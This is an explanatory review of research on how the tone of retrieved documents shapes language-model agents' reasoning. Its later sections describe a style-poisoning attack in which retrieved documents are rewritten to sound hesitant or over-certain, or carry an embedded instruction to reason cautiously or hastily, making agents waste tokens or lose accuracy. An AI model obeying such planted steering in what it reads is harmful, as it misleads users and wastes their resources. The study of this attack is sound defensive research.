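# How the tone of retrieved documents affects the reasoning of language models

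## What does it mean for a model to follow the tone of what it reads?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Many now work as agents, which search for documents, read the results, and write out their reasoning before choosing a next step. The tone of those documents could affect the reasoning independently of the facts they contain.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for the birth date of Elena Marsh, a British architect. The agent searches and retrieves a short biography, which exists in three versions.

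| Version | What the agent reads | What it might write next | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Elena Marsh (born 4 March 1961) is a British architect. | The biography gives 4 March 1961, and it is about the architect the user named. | Answers |
| Hesitant | It appears that Elena Marsh, perhaps best known as a British architect, was born on 4 March 1961. | It appears that the date is 4 March 1961, but I may need a second source. | Searches again |
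| Over-certain | Elena Marsh, obviously a British architect, was undoubtedly born on 4 March 1961. | The date is clearly 4 March 1961. | Answers at once, without checking that this is the right Elena Marsh |

Such versions are paired documents. They state the same facts about Marsh in different tones, so the date itself cannot explain why the agent acts differently. The difference could still be due to chance, because the software usually draws each word at random from a weighted list, and one agent can behave differently on two readings of the same page. A fair test therefore needs many runs of each version.

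### From predicted words to an agent that searches

*A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) gives the standard description of a language model, which assigns probabilities to sentences and predicts the most probable next word from the words so far. In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, called its context, and gives every possible token a probability of coming next, written P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) for token number t. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If the context contains a hesitant sentence, every later prediction therefore depends partly on that sentence.

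Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe pre-training as the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an immense amount of text and becomes a base model. Among other things, it learns style. Their example is a model that has seen enough nineteenth-century romantic English poetry to write new poems in the same manner. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) makes the more general point that to predict a broad range of text, a base model has to model the many kinds of speakers who produce it. These presumably include hesitant biographers and pompous officials.

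Further training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers as an assistant. According to the same paper, the standard procedure trains the model to predict only the assistant's words, with the user's words serving only as context. An instruction-tuned model therefore has its own trained manner, but it still bases every prediction on a context that other people partly wrote.

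In retrieval-augmented generation, a search engine or an internal database finds passages relevant to the question, and the software adds them to the context before the model continues predicting. Bengio and colleagues list more accurate answers as one of the technique's purposes. The basic technique doesn't separate facts from the wording around them, so a date such as "4 March 1961" and a hedge such as "it appears that" reach the model in the same string of tokens.

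An agent repeats this in a loop. In the loop most relevant here, from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the agent writes a thought, takes an action, and receives an observation, which is whatever text the action returns. For questions about facts, the agent had three simple actions. Search returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page did not exist. Lookup returned the page's next sentence containing a given phrase. Finish gave the answer and ended the run. In the Marsh example, the search for her name is an action, the biography is an observation, and the sentences in the third column of the table are the thought that comes next.

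In this scheme, a thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. It only makes the context longer. If c_t is the context at step t, made up of all the observations and actions so far, then c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought). The model chooses its next action from that longer context. Once the agent has written "I may need a second source", both those words and the biography, which is still in the context, influence whether it searches or answers.

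The loop also failed when nobody had altered the tone of the documents. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Of the failed runs, 47% contained reasoning errors, and in one frequent pattern the agent kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% failed because a search returned nothing useful. Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, fewer than 1% took seven steps. An agent that searches for Marsh's birthday five times after reading a hesitant biography may therefore be showing a weakness unrelated to the hesitant tone, and the only way to tell is to check how the same agent does on the plain version.

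### Reasoning on request and reasoning by training

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes on the way to an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, and they elicited it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Eight examples were enough for PaLM 540B, a large Google model, to set a new record on a collection of mathematical word problems. Yao and colleagues used the same method to make their agents reason. Their prompts held six complete runs for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, a test in which the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim. People wrote all the thoughts in those runs, and the model received no further training for the main results. So the manner of the model's thoughts already came from its context, and a retrieved document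 adds to that context.

Newer reasoning models write a chain of thought because their developers trained them to. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) rewarded a base model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between two markers. The reward did not depend on the style of the reasoning. During training, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning took on a recognisable voice. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model went back over its work.

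That reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began training the finished model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek noted that the mixing was most marked when the training prompts involved several languages. Language mixing is different from tone, but it suggests that a reward for right answers leaves the wording fairly free, and that features of the surrounding text can help determine the wording.

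When a model reasons on request, the examples in the prompt may cause it to express doubt. If it was trained to reason, the doubt may instead be a habit from training, since a model that writes "wait" while doing arithmetic will probably also write it while reading a plain biography. The training just described does not show whether such habits make a model harder to sway.

### Epistemic tone and register

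Epistemic tone is how certain or doubtful a text sounds, apart from the facts it states. In *Stance and engagement*, Hyland (2005) studied the devices that produce it, using 240 research articles from eight disciplines and interviews with academics. Hyland describes hedges, such as "possible", "might" and "perhaps", as devices writers use to withhold full commitment to a claim. Boosters, such as "clearly" and "obviously", express certainty. Both tend to come in clusters, so one hedge is often followed by another a few words later.

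*Navigating the Grey Area* (Kaitlyn Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) sorts the devices more finely and distinguishes two kinds of hedge. Approximators, such as "about" or "roughly", change the content of a claim. "Born about 1961" is a vaguer fact than "born on 4 March 1961". Plausibility shields, such as "I think", leave the content alone and lower the speaker's commitment to it. To keep the facts the same across paired documents, a tester has to use shields and avoid approximators.

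The same typology covers factive verbs, such as "know" and "realize", which take the truth of a claim for granted. For example, "few people realize that Marsh was born in March" presupposes that she was. The typology also covers evidentials, which indicate where a claim comes from and can strengthen it ("according to her birth certificate") or weaken it ("reportedly"). Evidentials make it harder to separate tone from fact, because they can add information, such as the existence of a birth certificate. If only one of two paired documents mentions the certificate, the documents differ in content as well as tone.

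Tone is also an unreliable gauge of what a writer believes. Hedges can show modesty or deference to colleagues, and boosters can show solidarity with readers. One sociologist told Hyland about building a façade of authority in print: "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say." A model that took its confidence from such prose would be following a convention of the discipline rather than the writer's beliefs.

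Register is broader, and means the variety of language that belongs to a situation. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, distinguish it from style in the linguist's strict sense, which is the language habits of a person or group. Legal, bureaucratic and conversational English are registers, and their features usually serve some purpose in the situation. The US government's plain-language guides describe features of the bureaucratic register in order to discourage them. *Writing for understanding* objects to passive sentences that leave out who acted, and to verbs turned into nouns, such as "conducts an analysis" instead of "analyzes". *Principles of plain language* also objects to doublets such as "due and payable" and unnecessary intensifiers such as "totally".

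A bureaucratic biography of Marsh might read, "Records on file indicate 4 March 1961 as the date of birth of the above-named individual." This sentence attributes the date to records but contains neither "perhaps" nor "undoubtedly". Some readers may find it more authoritative than the plain version, and others may find it evasive. Register and epistemic tone can therefore vary separately, so a result about hesitant documents can't be assumed to hold for official ones without a separate test.

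### Four things that "following the tone" can mean

Suppose that an agent reads the hesitant biography and something changes. At least four different changes would count, loosely, as following its tone.

The model might copy words from what it reads. For example, a retrieved biography contains "it appears", and so does the model's next thought. This is called linguistic convergence, the tendency to sound more like the text one is responding to. A researcher can detect it by counting hedges and boosters in the model's thoughts, excluding any retrieved text. Zhou and colleagues suggest that language models may be mimicking language they have observed, and that their wording may not reflect real uncertainty. One reason they give is that, in a popular training dataset, expressions of uncertainty were associated with answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty with questions.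 A model that learned this pattern could write "I think" merely because answers often begin that way.

A model might report the source's doubt, as in "The biography is tentative about the date." This is a true statement about the biography, and a user who has to rely on the answer would want to know it. A model that omits the doubt follows the source's tone less closely but serves its user worse. A simple word count could score this sentence much like a hedge copied from the source, but the sentence attributes the doubt to the biography, so the model can go on to say that a birth register confirms the date.

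The model might change its belief. Belief here means the probability the model gives to an answer, whether or not language models have beliefs as people do. We can measure the change by comparing P(4 March 1961 | question, plain biography) with P(4 March 1961 | question, hesitant biography). Suppose the first is 0.95 and the second is 0.70, so the tone has moved the model's belief. This can happen without any hedge in the model's thought, and the thought can also be full of "perhaps" when the probability has not moved.

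The model might also change what it does, by searching again or stopping early. We can measure how many searches it makes, how long the run lasts and when it answers. Extra searches take time and money. Stopping early does no harm if the biography is right, but if it is wrong or describes another Elena Marsh, the model loses the chance to find out.

One of these changes can cause another, but finding two together doesn't show that it did. When the agent copies a hedge from the hesitantly worded biography into its thought, the hedge becomes part of the context and may make another search more likely. But the biography is also in the context, and it could cause the hedge and the search independently. To show that the wording of the thought caused the search, a researcher would have to change the thought, leave the document unchanged, and check whether the agent still searched.

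Research on the four ways a model can follow tone is uneven. Studies of style convergence mainly concern copied words, and studies of summaries mainly concern whether a report keeps the uncertainty expressed in its source. Experiments with confident and hedged claims test belief, at least as far as a model's answers reveal it. Conduct can be observed only when an agent has something to do, such as a search it can repeat or cut short.

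In *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer* (December 2025), Xingfu Zhou and Pengfei Wang hypothesize that agents align with the epistemic tone of the documents they retrieve as well as with the facts, and call this "mimetic behavior". They tested the hypothesis by giving agents altered documents. Support for it in one of the four senses would not by itself establish it in the other three.

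## Do language models take on the style of their context in general?

If a hesitant biography can make an agent's reasoning hesitant, models should also pick up the style of other text they respond to. Most of the evidence comes from conversation. People who talk to each other tend to start using more similar wording, mostly without noticing. Linguists have long had ways to measure this, and several groups have now applied them to language models.

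### Putting models in the place of human speakers

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen models take over one side of existing human conversations. The models came from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families and ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, with a base and an instruction-tuned version of each size. The conversations were everyday dialogues from DailyDialog, scenes from film scripts, and NPR interviews. After seeing at least five turns of a conversation, a model replaced one of the speakers and wrote that speaker's remaining turns.

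The researchers compared each of the model's turns with the other speaker's latest turn, and did the same for two controls. One control was the turn that the person originally spoke at that point. The other was a turn picked at random from the same collection, which shows how similar two turns are likely to be by chance.

For length and for function words, the similarity score was

1 − |a − b| / (a + b),

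where a is the figure for the new turn and b is the figure for the turn before it. If the other speaker uses 12 words and the model replies with 8, the difference is 4 and the sum is 20, so the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. Two turns of equal length score 1. Function words are grammatical words such as "the", "and" and "not", which depend less on the topic than nouns do. For these, a and b are the rates at which the two turns use one class of words, such as articles, and the researchers scored nine classes. They also measured how far the two turns shared proper nouns, and what share of the words in the new turn were absent from the turn before.

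Sixteen models and three collections gave 48 settings for each comparison.

| Feature | Model closer to the previous turn than a random turn was | Model closer than the human turn was |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 39 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Share of new words | 41 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Shared proper nouns | 48 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| Function words | 44 of 48, averaged over the nine classes | 5 to 27 of 48, depending on the class |

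These figures include only statistically significant differences, except for the 44, which counts every setting where the model's average was higher. The length figures are less reliable than the others because the paper's appendix lists the same sixteen length scores for the radio interviews as for the films.

Base models mostly converged more than instruction-tuned ones. In the everyday dialogues, 69% of the words in the largest base Gemma's turns were new, compared with 76% for both its instruction-tuned version and people. Proper nouns were an exception, as the instruction-tuned Gemma repeated names more, scoring 0.067 compared with 0.020 for the base version and 0.015 for people. Larger models tended to converge slightly less than smaller ones, but none of the correlations with size was significant. The paper's abstract lists both size and instruction tuning as factors, but the evidence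 for size is much weaker.

Some of the apparent convergence has little to do with the context. Most turns contain no quantifiers (words such as "some" or "many"), so a model that seldom uses them will match most turns regardless of context. Blevins and colleagues found that the largest base Llama used fewer quantifiers than people did, and that it fell short at similar rates whether the previous turn contained a quantifier (28.6%) or not (24.1%). In contrast, the largest instruction-tuned Gemma used so many conjunctions that it appeared not to adapt to its context.

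The same problem would arise with hedges. A model that constantly writes "perhaps" will look as if it has matched a hesitant document, even if it writes that way whatever it reads. Comparing the same model's behaviour on paired documents avoids this, because its usual rate of hedging is the same for both.

Blevins and colleagues also compared each model's first turn with all five turns before it. People sounded more like their own earlier turns than like their partner's, and on most measures the models similarly sounded more like the person whose part they had taken. The models therefore did more than average the styles in their context.

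### Real conversations with a chatbot

Film scripts and interviews are a long way from how people use chatbots. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages, from the time when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This study used a different measure, which takes account of how often a speaker uses a feature anyway:

P(reply has the feature | previous turn has it) − P(reply has the feature).

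Suppose half of a model's replies contain a negation, but 71% do when the user's turn contains one. The score is then 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21, about what ChatGPT scored for negations in English. Users scored 0.08 when replying to ChatGPT.

Averaged over all classes of function words, the convergence scores in English were 0.068 for ChatGPT and 0.035 for its users. For common nouns, they were 0.442 and 0.141. ChatGPT converged more than its users did in all eight languages, but this did not consistently increase as conversations went on. The users converged on ChatGPT about as much as people in two other collections converged on each other.

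The noun result is the largest but probably the least informative about style, because a user who asks about a contract will get an answer about a contract. Blevins tried to limit this by choosing nouns that had a synonym wherever the language resources allowed. The function-word result is better evidence, but it is small, and length may explain some of it. Longer questions are more likely to contain a negation, and they may also get longer answers, which are more likely to contain one.

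### What further training changes

A researcher can separate style from subject by sending a model the same request in two styles. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests and produced several versions of each, including informal English, formal English, British spelling and African American English. They tested ten open model families at successive stages of training. Their convergence ratio divides the difference between the replies by the difference between the requests. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and a ratio of 0 means the style of the request had no effect on the replies. They left out any run of four words that the reply shared with the request, so that repeating the user's phrases would not raise the ratio.

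One model with 7 billion parameters shows the general pattern. Its ratio for following British spelling was 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after training on example replies, and 0.058 after preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two replies. Its ratio for informal style fell from 0.413 to 0.009. The size of that drop apparently depends on the request's layout, since another figure in the paper gives only 0.023 for the same base model. But with the layout fixed, preference training lowered convergence to informal style in all ten model families.

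By contrast, models responded to formal requests in a more formal style at every stage, and the 7-billion-parameter model still had a ratio of 0.141 after preference training. One of the paper's two automatic formality scorers failed a check against human judgements, so the exact number may not be reliable.

The models could still write in other styles. When Kou and colleagues asked the same model to reply in African American English, it used the features of that variety at 57% of the rate found in authentic text, compared with under 1% in its ordinary replies. Further training seems to have changed the model's default style, but a default can be overridden when the context calls for another style.

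### Register fixation

In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence against the idea that models are simply mimics. They counted verbs of obligation, such as "must", "should" and "have to", in texts that people and models had written for the same purposes. In short fiction, people used these verbs 25.7 times per 10,000 words and GPT-4o used them 7.6 times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same 150 prompts, used them 9.7 times. In another collection, of replies to people seeking personal advice or moral judgements, all eleven models used these verbs much less often than people did.

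The gap was widest for the more conversational forms. In news-style narratives and answers to questions, people wrote "can't" 4.9 times per 10,000 words and models 0.9 times. Models also wrote the more formal "cannot" more often than people did. Hart and colleagues call this register fixation. On their account, models learned the norms of formal written prose in training and apply them even where people write informally.

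The models did adjust to the genre, so "fixation" is a strong word for what they found. GPT-4o used more than three times as many verbs of obligation in student essays as in fiction. ChatGPT used "need to" more often than people when answering questions, but GPT-4o hardly used it in persuasive essays, where students used it often. The proposed cause, that models simply reflect published prose, is also uncertain. If it were right, models should come closest to human rates on the verbs that have become more common in books, but for the positive verbs the correlation went slightly the other way.

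A model can show both register fixation and convergence, because fixation concerns its usual level and convergence concerns how that level changes. Suppose people use 50 verbs of obligation per 10,000 words in some setting and a model uses 20. If the model uses 25 after reading a text full of them, it has converged on the text but still uses them half as often as people do. Hart and colleagues mostly compared levels. Their fiction prompts were also short, so the models had little informal text to converge on.

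For an agent that reads documents, the two findings suggest that a chatty web page will have little effect on the style of an instruction-tuned model, while a formal document may have more, since the model already tends to write formally. Neither finding is about hesitancy, and Hart and colleagues did not study words like "might" or "perhaps". They do describe Yao and Liu's (2025) comparison of academic book reviews, in which ChatGPT used significantly fewer hedges than human reviewers. A model that hedges less might reduce a document's hedging instead of copying it.

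### Style in written reasoning

The results so far all concern text that a model writes for someone else to read. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at the reasoning that models write before making a decision. Five models had to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the higher life expectancy or the better "vibes". In four conditions, the model had to reason as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In the fifth, "neutral" condition, it was given only the question.

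The style of the reasoning changed with the task. It was most formal for the school essay and least formal for the video script, and contractions were five to ten times as common in the Reddit and video conditions as in the neutral one. Hedges were most common in the neutral condition, where they reached 1.81% of words on the life-expectancy question. In the news condition, the first announcement of a winner came 50% to 61% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the question, compared with 61% to 79% in the other conditions.

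These results show that the tone of written reasoning is easy to change, and that formality and hedging can change separately, since the most formal condition did not have the most hedges. They also show that a plain prompt has its own style, which matters when a researcher uses the plain version of a document as the baseline. But Trhlik and colleagues told the models what kind of text they were writing, such as a Reddit post. An agent that finds a Reddit post in its search results has not been told to write one.

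The models' choices changed along with their style, and one check suggests that the task could change those choices even without written reasoning. The researchers reran the country comparisons on Llama 3.3 70B and made it answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The number of significant differences between conditions rose from 22 of 60 to 41 of 60.

When several models work together, each one reads text that other models have written. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, simulated 7,500 discussions in which groups of two, three or five models agreed on short labels for online comments. After each turn, the model summed up its message in one sentence, and the later speakers saw these summaries. The researchers measured expressed confidence as

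(certainty words − hedges) / total words or word pieces.

A message of 50 words with three certainty words and one hedge would therefore score 2/50 = 0.04.

Expressed confidence rose in every model over the rounds. The models' labels also became more alike, though less steadily than the paper's text suggests. With one prompt, the overlap between two models' final labels was 0.77 after one round of discussion, 0.51 after two and 0.78 after four.

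The rise in confidence could come from models picking up an assured tone from each other, but there are other possible explanations. Models that have settled on a label have less to be unsure about, and a single model might also start to sound more certain if it kept revising its own label. One model's messages included its chain of thought, which may be why it seemed the most hesitant. Parfenova and colleagues did not set out to separate these causes. Doing so would require keeping the label the same while varying how confidently the earlier speakers proposed it.

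### Bureaucratic wording

Very little research deals specifically with bureaucratic language. The closest controlled test is *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026), which rewrote mathematics and science questions in different tones while keeping every number and relationship the same. It focused mainly on emotional wording, which typically lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points across eighteen models. Wording full of disgust lowered accuracy the most.

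Dokme and colleagues then tested other unusual styles to see whether any odd wording would also lower accuracy. Neither bureaucratic nor archaic wording did, even though the bureaucratic questions received the lowest ratings for naturalness. By one measure, the bureaucratic questions were easier for a model to predict than the originals, perhaps because official phrases are repetitive. Disgusting wording that contained no emotion words lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, so the researchers concluded that emotionally loaded content does the damage by competing for the model's attention.

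This suggests that bureaucratic wording doesn't make models worse at arithmetic, but it is less useful for judging an agent. The bureaucratic text was the question itself, whereas an agent finds such text in a document and has to decide how much to rely on it. Each question also had a single right answer, and the researchers scored only whether the model reached it, so a model could have reasoned in long, impersonal sentences and taken twice as many steps without lowering its score.

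No published study appears to isolate how a bureaucratic document affects the reasoning of an agent that retrieves it. The nearest evidence is that models keep answering formal requests formally, but formal English is much broader than bureaucratic English.

A future test would also have to rule out the effect of the subject. In the country comparisons, models used more nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, common in bureaucratic prose) when asked about democracy and life expectancy. These made up about 5.5% of words, compared with 3.5% for questions about matters such as "vibes", whatever kind of text the model was writing. Hart and colleagues also cite Reinhart and colleagues (2025), who found that instruction-tuned models use nominalisations more densely than people do. An agent that reads a ministry's tax guidance may therefore sound like an official because of the topic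 or its own habits, in which case it would have sounded the same after reading a plain summary.

### From replies to private reasoning

Unlike a partner's turn, a retrieved document is not addressed to the model, and the software usually marks it as a search result. Models in the dialogue experiment sounded more like the speaker whose part they had taken, so an agent might keep its own style rather than adopt a document's. But if one of the agent's thoughts does pick up a hedge from a biography, the same tendency could make the hedge persist, because later thoughts may copy it as part of the agent's own style.

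A model's reasoning is also not addressed to a conversational partner. People match each other's style partly to get on with each other, and a chatbot's training may reward a style that users like, but neither reason applies to a note that an agent writes before its next search. Preference training mostly works on replies, and it is unclear how far its effect on informal style extends to reasoning. A model trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, might take on a document's style more readily when it reasons, or it might keep to its own fixed habits. We cannot infer which from how the same model talks to users.

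The dialogue studies also measured words such as articles and pronouns, which are a poor guide to whether a model picks up a document's doubtful tone. An agent can match a document's articles and pronouns while dropping all its hedges. It can also copy a single "perhaps" that hardly affects the scores in those studies but leads it to search again. In ordinary conversation, people also tend to sound doubtful when they have a reason to be, so a model that replies doubtfully may be responding to the reason rather than the tone. Testing whether tone alone is enough requires an experiment with paired documents that differ only in tone.

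## What happened when agents read the same facts in a hesitant or a certain tone?

Zhou and Wang's experiment of December 2025 comes closest so far to testing agents with paired documents. Each agent received a question and five retrieved documents, which all kept their original wording in the comparison runs. In the other runs, a language model had rewritten one document to sound either hesitant or over-certain. Zhou and Wang required the rewrites to keep the underlying facts. They studied the rewriting as a possible attack on agents, but their results are also relevant to ordinary documents with a similar tone.

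Agents read the hesitant documents mainly in HotpotQA, whose multi-passage questions give an agent many occasions to search again. They read the over-certain documents mainly in FEVER, where an agent that accepts a claim too quickly will make mistakes. The score for HotpotQA was exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, and the score for FEVER was the share of claims the agent judged correctly.

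Zhou and Wang simulated the retrieval, so the rewritten document was always among the five. They measured what an agent does with such a document, but not how often a real search engine would return one.

### Three kinds of agent

The simplest of the three agents ran the ReAct loop for at most ten steps.

The second agent ran the same loop but also critiqued itself, reviewing its progress and looking for errors. Zhou and Wang call this agent Reflexion, but the original Reflexion works differently. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains that the original agent first completes a whole attempt. An evaluator then scores the attempt, and another model turns the score into written advice, which the agent reads before trying again. When *Reflexion* (2023) applied this method to HotpotQA, the agent learned only whether its last answer had succeeded or failed, and it retried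 the questions it had failed. Its self-criticism therefore started from a known error. Zhou and Wang's agent criticises itself mid-run, before anyone has told it whether it is right, so it has to find reasons for doubt in its own notes and the documents.

The third agent used Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model writes several possible next thoughts, judges them, and continues from the most promising. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) illustrates it with a puzzle in which the model has to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model might propose several first moves, including 10 − 4 = 6, and judge which of them can still lead to 24. This one can, because 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24. Zhou and Wang's version wrote three candidate thoughts at each step, had a voting module score them, and went at most five steps deep. Because it explored so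 many paths, this agent used about seven times as many tokens as the ReAct agent even with the original documents.

### What the agents did

The main results come from two models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B. Each cell in the table gives the score, then the number of tokens used. In the "open instruction" rows, the document kept its facts but included an instruction for the agent to reason either very cautiously or hastily.

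| Model, task and document | ReAct | Reflexion | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1, HotpotQA, original | 0.84; 2.1k | 0.87; 4.5k | 0.89; 15.2k |
| gpt-4.1, HotpotQA, open instruction to be cautious | 0.84; 3.9k | 0.86; 8.2k | 0.89; 28.5k |
| gpt-4.1, HotpotQA, hesitant rewrite | 0.83; 4.3k | 0.85; 13.1k | 0.88; 32.4k |
| Qwen3-32B, FEVER, original | 0.72; 1.8k | 0.75; 3.2k | 0.78; 11.5k |
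| Qwen3-32B, FEVER, open instruction to be hasty | 0.61; 1.7k | 0.63; 3.0k | 0.65; 11.2k |
| Qwen3-32B, FEVER, over-certain rewrite | 0.55; 1.6k | 0.58; 2.9k | 0.62; 10.8k |

One hesitant document among the five roughly doubled the number of tokens gpt-4.1 used as a ReAct or Tree of Thoughts agent, and almost tripled it as a Reflexion agent. Its score fell by only one or two points. An agent like this, asked for Elena Marsh's birth date, would look her up repeatedly and then give the same date it could have given at the start.

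The extra work did not improve accuracy. This fits an older result from *Reflexion*, in which plain ReAct agents simply retried the HotpotQA questions they had failed and solved none of them.

With the over-certain document, by contrast, Qwen3-32B lost 16 or 17 percentage points of accuracy in every design, while its token use fell by only 6% to 11%. Zhou and Wang describe the loss as about 22%, which is relative to the original score.

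They attribute these errors to skipped checks, but token use fell only slightly, so the agents may instead have done nearly as much checking as before and put too much trust in what they read. Accuracy scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because either problem would produce wrong answers.

A record of which documents an agent opened can show whether it answered wrongly because it never opened the correction or despite having opened it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had ten models search small collections of invented documents, and logged every query, opened document and final answer. In one test, a document that supported a wrong answer came first on the results page. Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't open the correcting document, and in none of the 58 where it did. MiniMax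 M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of 181 runs even after opening the correcting document. Qwen3-32B's errors on FEVER could be of either kind.

### Why self-critique could enlarge the effect

According to Zhou and Wang, the agent treats hesitation in the self-critique step as a sign that its work so far is inadequate. Suppose an agent reads the hesitant biography of Marsh and writes that the date may need a second source. In the critique step, the agent has to look for errors, so it takes up that remark and concludes that the evidence is too weak. The context now contains a hesitant document, a hesitant thought and a critical review, and the agent searches again. If the search returns the same biography, the cycle repeats.

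A small change at each step is enough to make a run much longer. If an agent always has the same probability p of continuing after a step, it takes on average

1 / (1 − p)

steps. At p = 0.5 that is two steps, and at p = 0.75 it is four. If self-critique raised p a little further, to 0.83, the average would be nearly six. In a real agent p would vary from step to step, and these agents also had a step limit, but the arithmetic shows why a loop can turn a mild preference for checking into a large bill.

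There is some independent evidence that models overreact to disagreement. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then showed each model the supposed answer of another model, along with how often that other model was right. They compared the change in confidence with what Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, a model that is 80% sure of its answer should drop to 63% when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees:

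(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the prescribed amount when the advice opposed it. In the example, a drop that large would leave the model only 37% sure. Supporting advice changed its confidence by about the right amount, 1.1 times what was prescribed. A critical remark may therefore have more influence than a reassuring one.

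But those ratios come from runs in which the model could not see its earlier answer. After opposing advice, the model changed its answer 39% of the time when it could see the earlier one and 85% of the time when it could not. An agent that reviews its own notes can see its earlier conclusions, which should make it harder to sway. The advice also named a rival answer and appeared to come from someone else, whereas a self-critique may only express doubt.

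Repeated self-criticism can also make a model more confident. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, had four models review their own answers and stated confidence five times, with all earlier rounds in view. Llama became steadily less confident, Qwen became steadily more confident, and the two models trained to reason were mostly stable. Zong and colleagues conclude that repeated critique amplifies a tendency the model already has. If so, a critique step would prolong the search in some models and shorten it in others. They did not test gpt-4.1.

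The open-instruction rows are a more direct problem for Zhou and Wang's account. The cautious instruction was to put uncertainty into words as well as to search more. If hesitant wording in the agent's thoughts drove self-critique, this instruction should have affected the Reflexion agent most, but that agent's token use rose by 82%, compared with 86% for ReAct and 88% for Tree of Thoughts. Only the rewritten document affected the Reflexion agent much more than the others.

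One possible reason is that gpt-4.1 partly ignored the note because it was so obviously meant to steer the model, and wrote fewer doubtful thoughts than it was told to. Another is that the critique step responded to something in the rewritten document that the note lacked. The hesitant rewrites included statements that the available evidence was incomplete, and a reviewer looking for gaps would focus on those.

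Token use rose by 113% for Tree of Thoughts and 104% for ReAct, a small difference that gives little support to the broader claim that more complex agents amplify the effect. Tree of Thoughts added the most tokens, about 17,000, because it already used so many.

### Three measures of the reasoning

Zhou and Wang tracked three properties of the agent's own text at each step, because token counts show that an agent did more work but not how it reasoned. They call these three properties the Reasoning Style Vector.

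The first measure, V, is based on the agent's search queries and is high when the agent keeps looking for the same information. The second, S, stands for self-confidence. The third, A, stands for attention and tracks whether the agent keeps to its subject, based on the people, places and other entities named in its thoughts so far. None of the three uses the retrieved documents, so a hedge in the biography affects S only once the agent writes a hedge itself.

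For the ReAct agent, S is the share of marker words in a thought that express certainty. If c is the number of boosters and h the number of hedges, then

S = c / (c + h),

and a thought with no marker words scores 0. A score of 1 means that every marker word was a booster. The table applies the formula to three thoughts the agent might have about Marsh, on the assumption that "clearly" counts as a booster and "appears", "may" and "perhaps" as hedges.

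| Thought | Boosters | Hedges | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| It appears that the date is 4 March 1961, but I may need a second source. | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The biography gives 4 March 1961. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The biography has "perhaps", but the birth register clearly gives 4 March 1961. | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two thoughts get the same score, although only one of them expresses doubt. Most plain statements contain no marker words, so an agent that reasons in plain sentences will look as unsure as one that hedges constantly. A sudden fall in S could mean that the agent has begun to doubt or that it has just stopped using the word "clearly".

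In the third thought, the formula counts the reported "perhaps" as the agent's own, and so gives a well-supported conclusion a middling score. Leaving out the retrieved documents does not solve this, because the agent's own text contains the word.

Other measures avoid the first problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges and certainty markers separately, per 100 words. By that measure, the first thought in the table has a high rate of hedging and the second has none. Parfenova and colleagues scored their simulated discussions by subtracting hedges from certainty words. That score also distinguishes the two thoughts, because hedges make it negative and plain statements leave it at zero.

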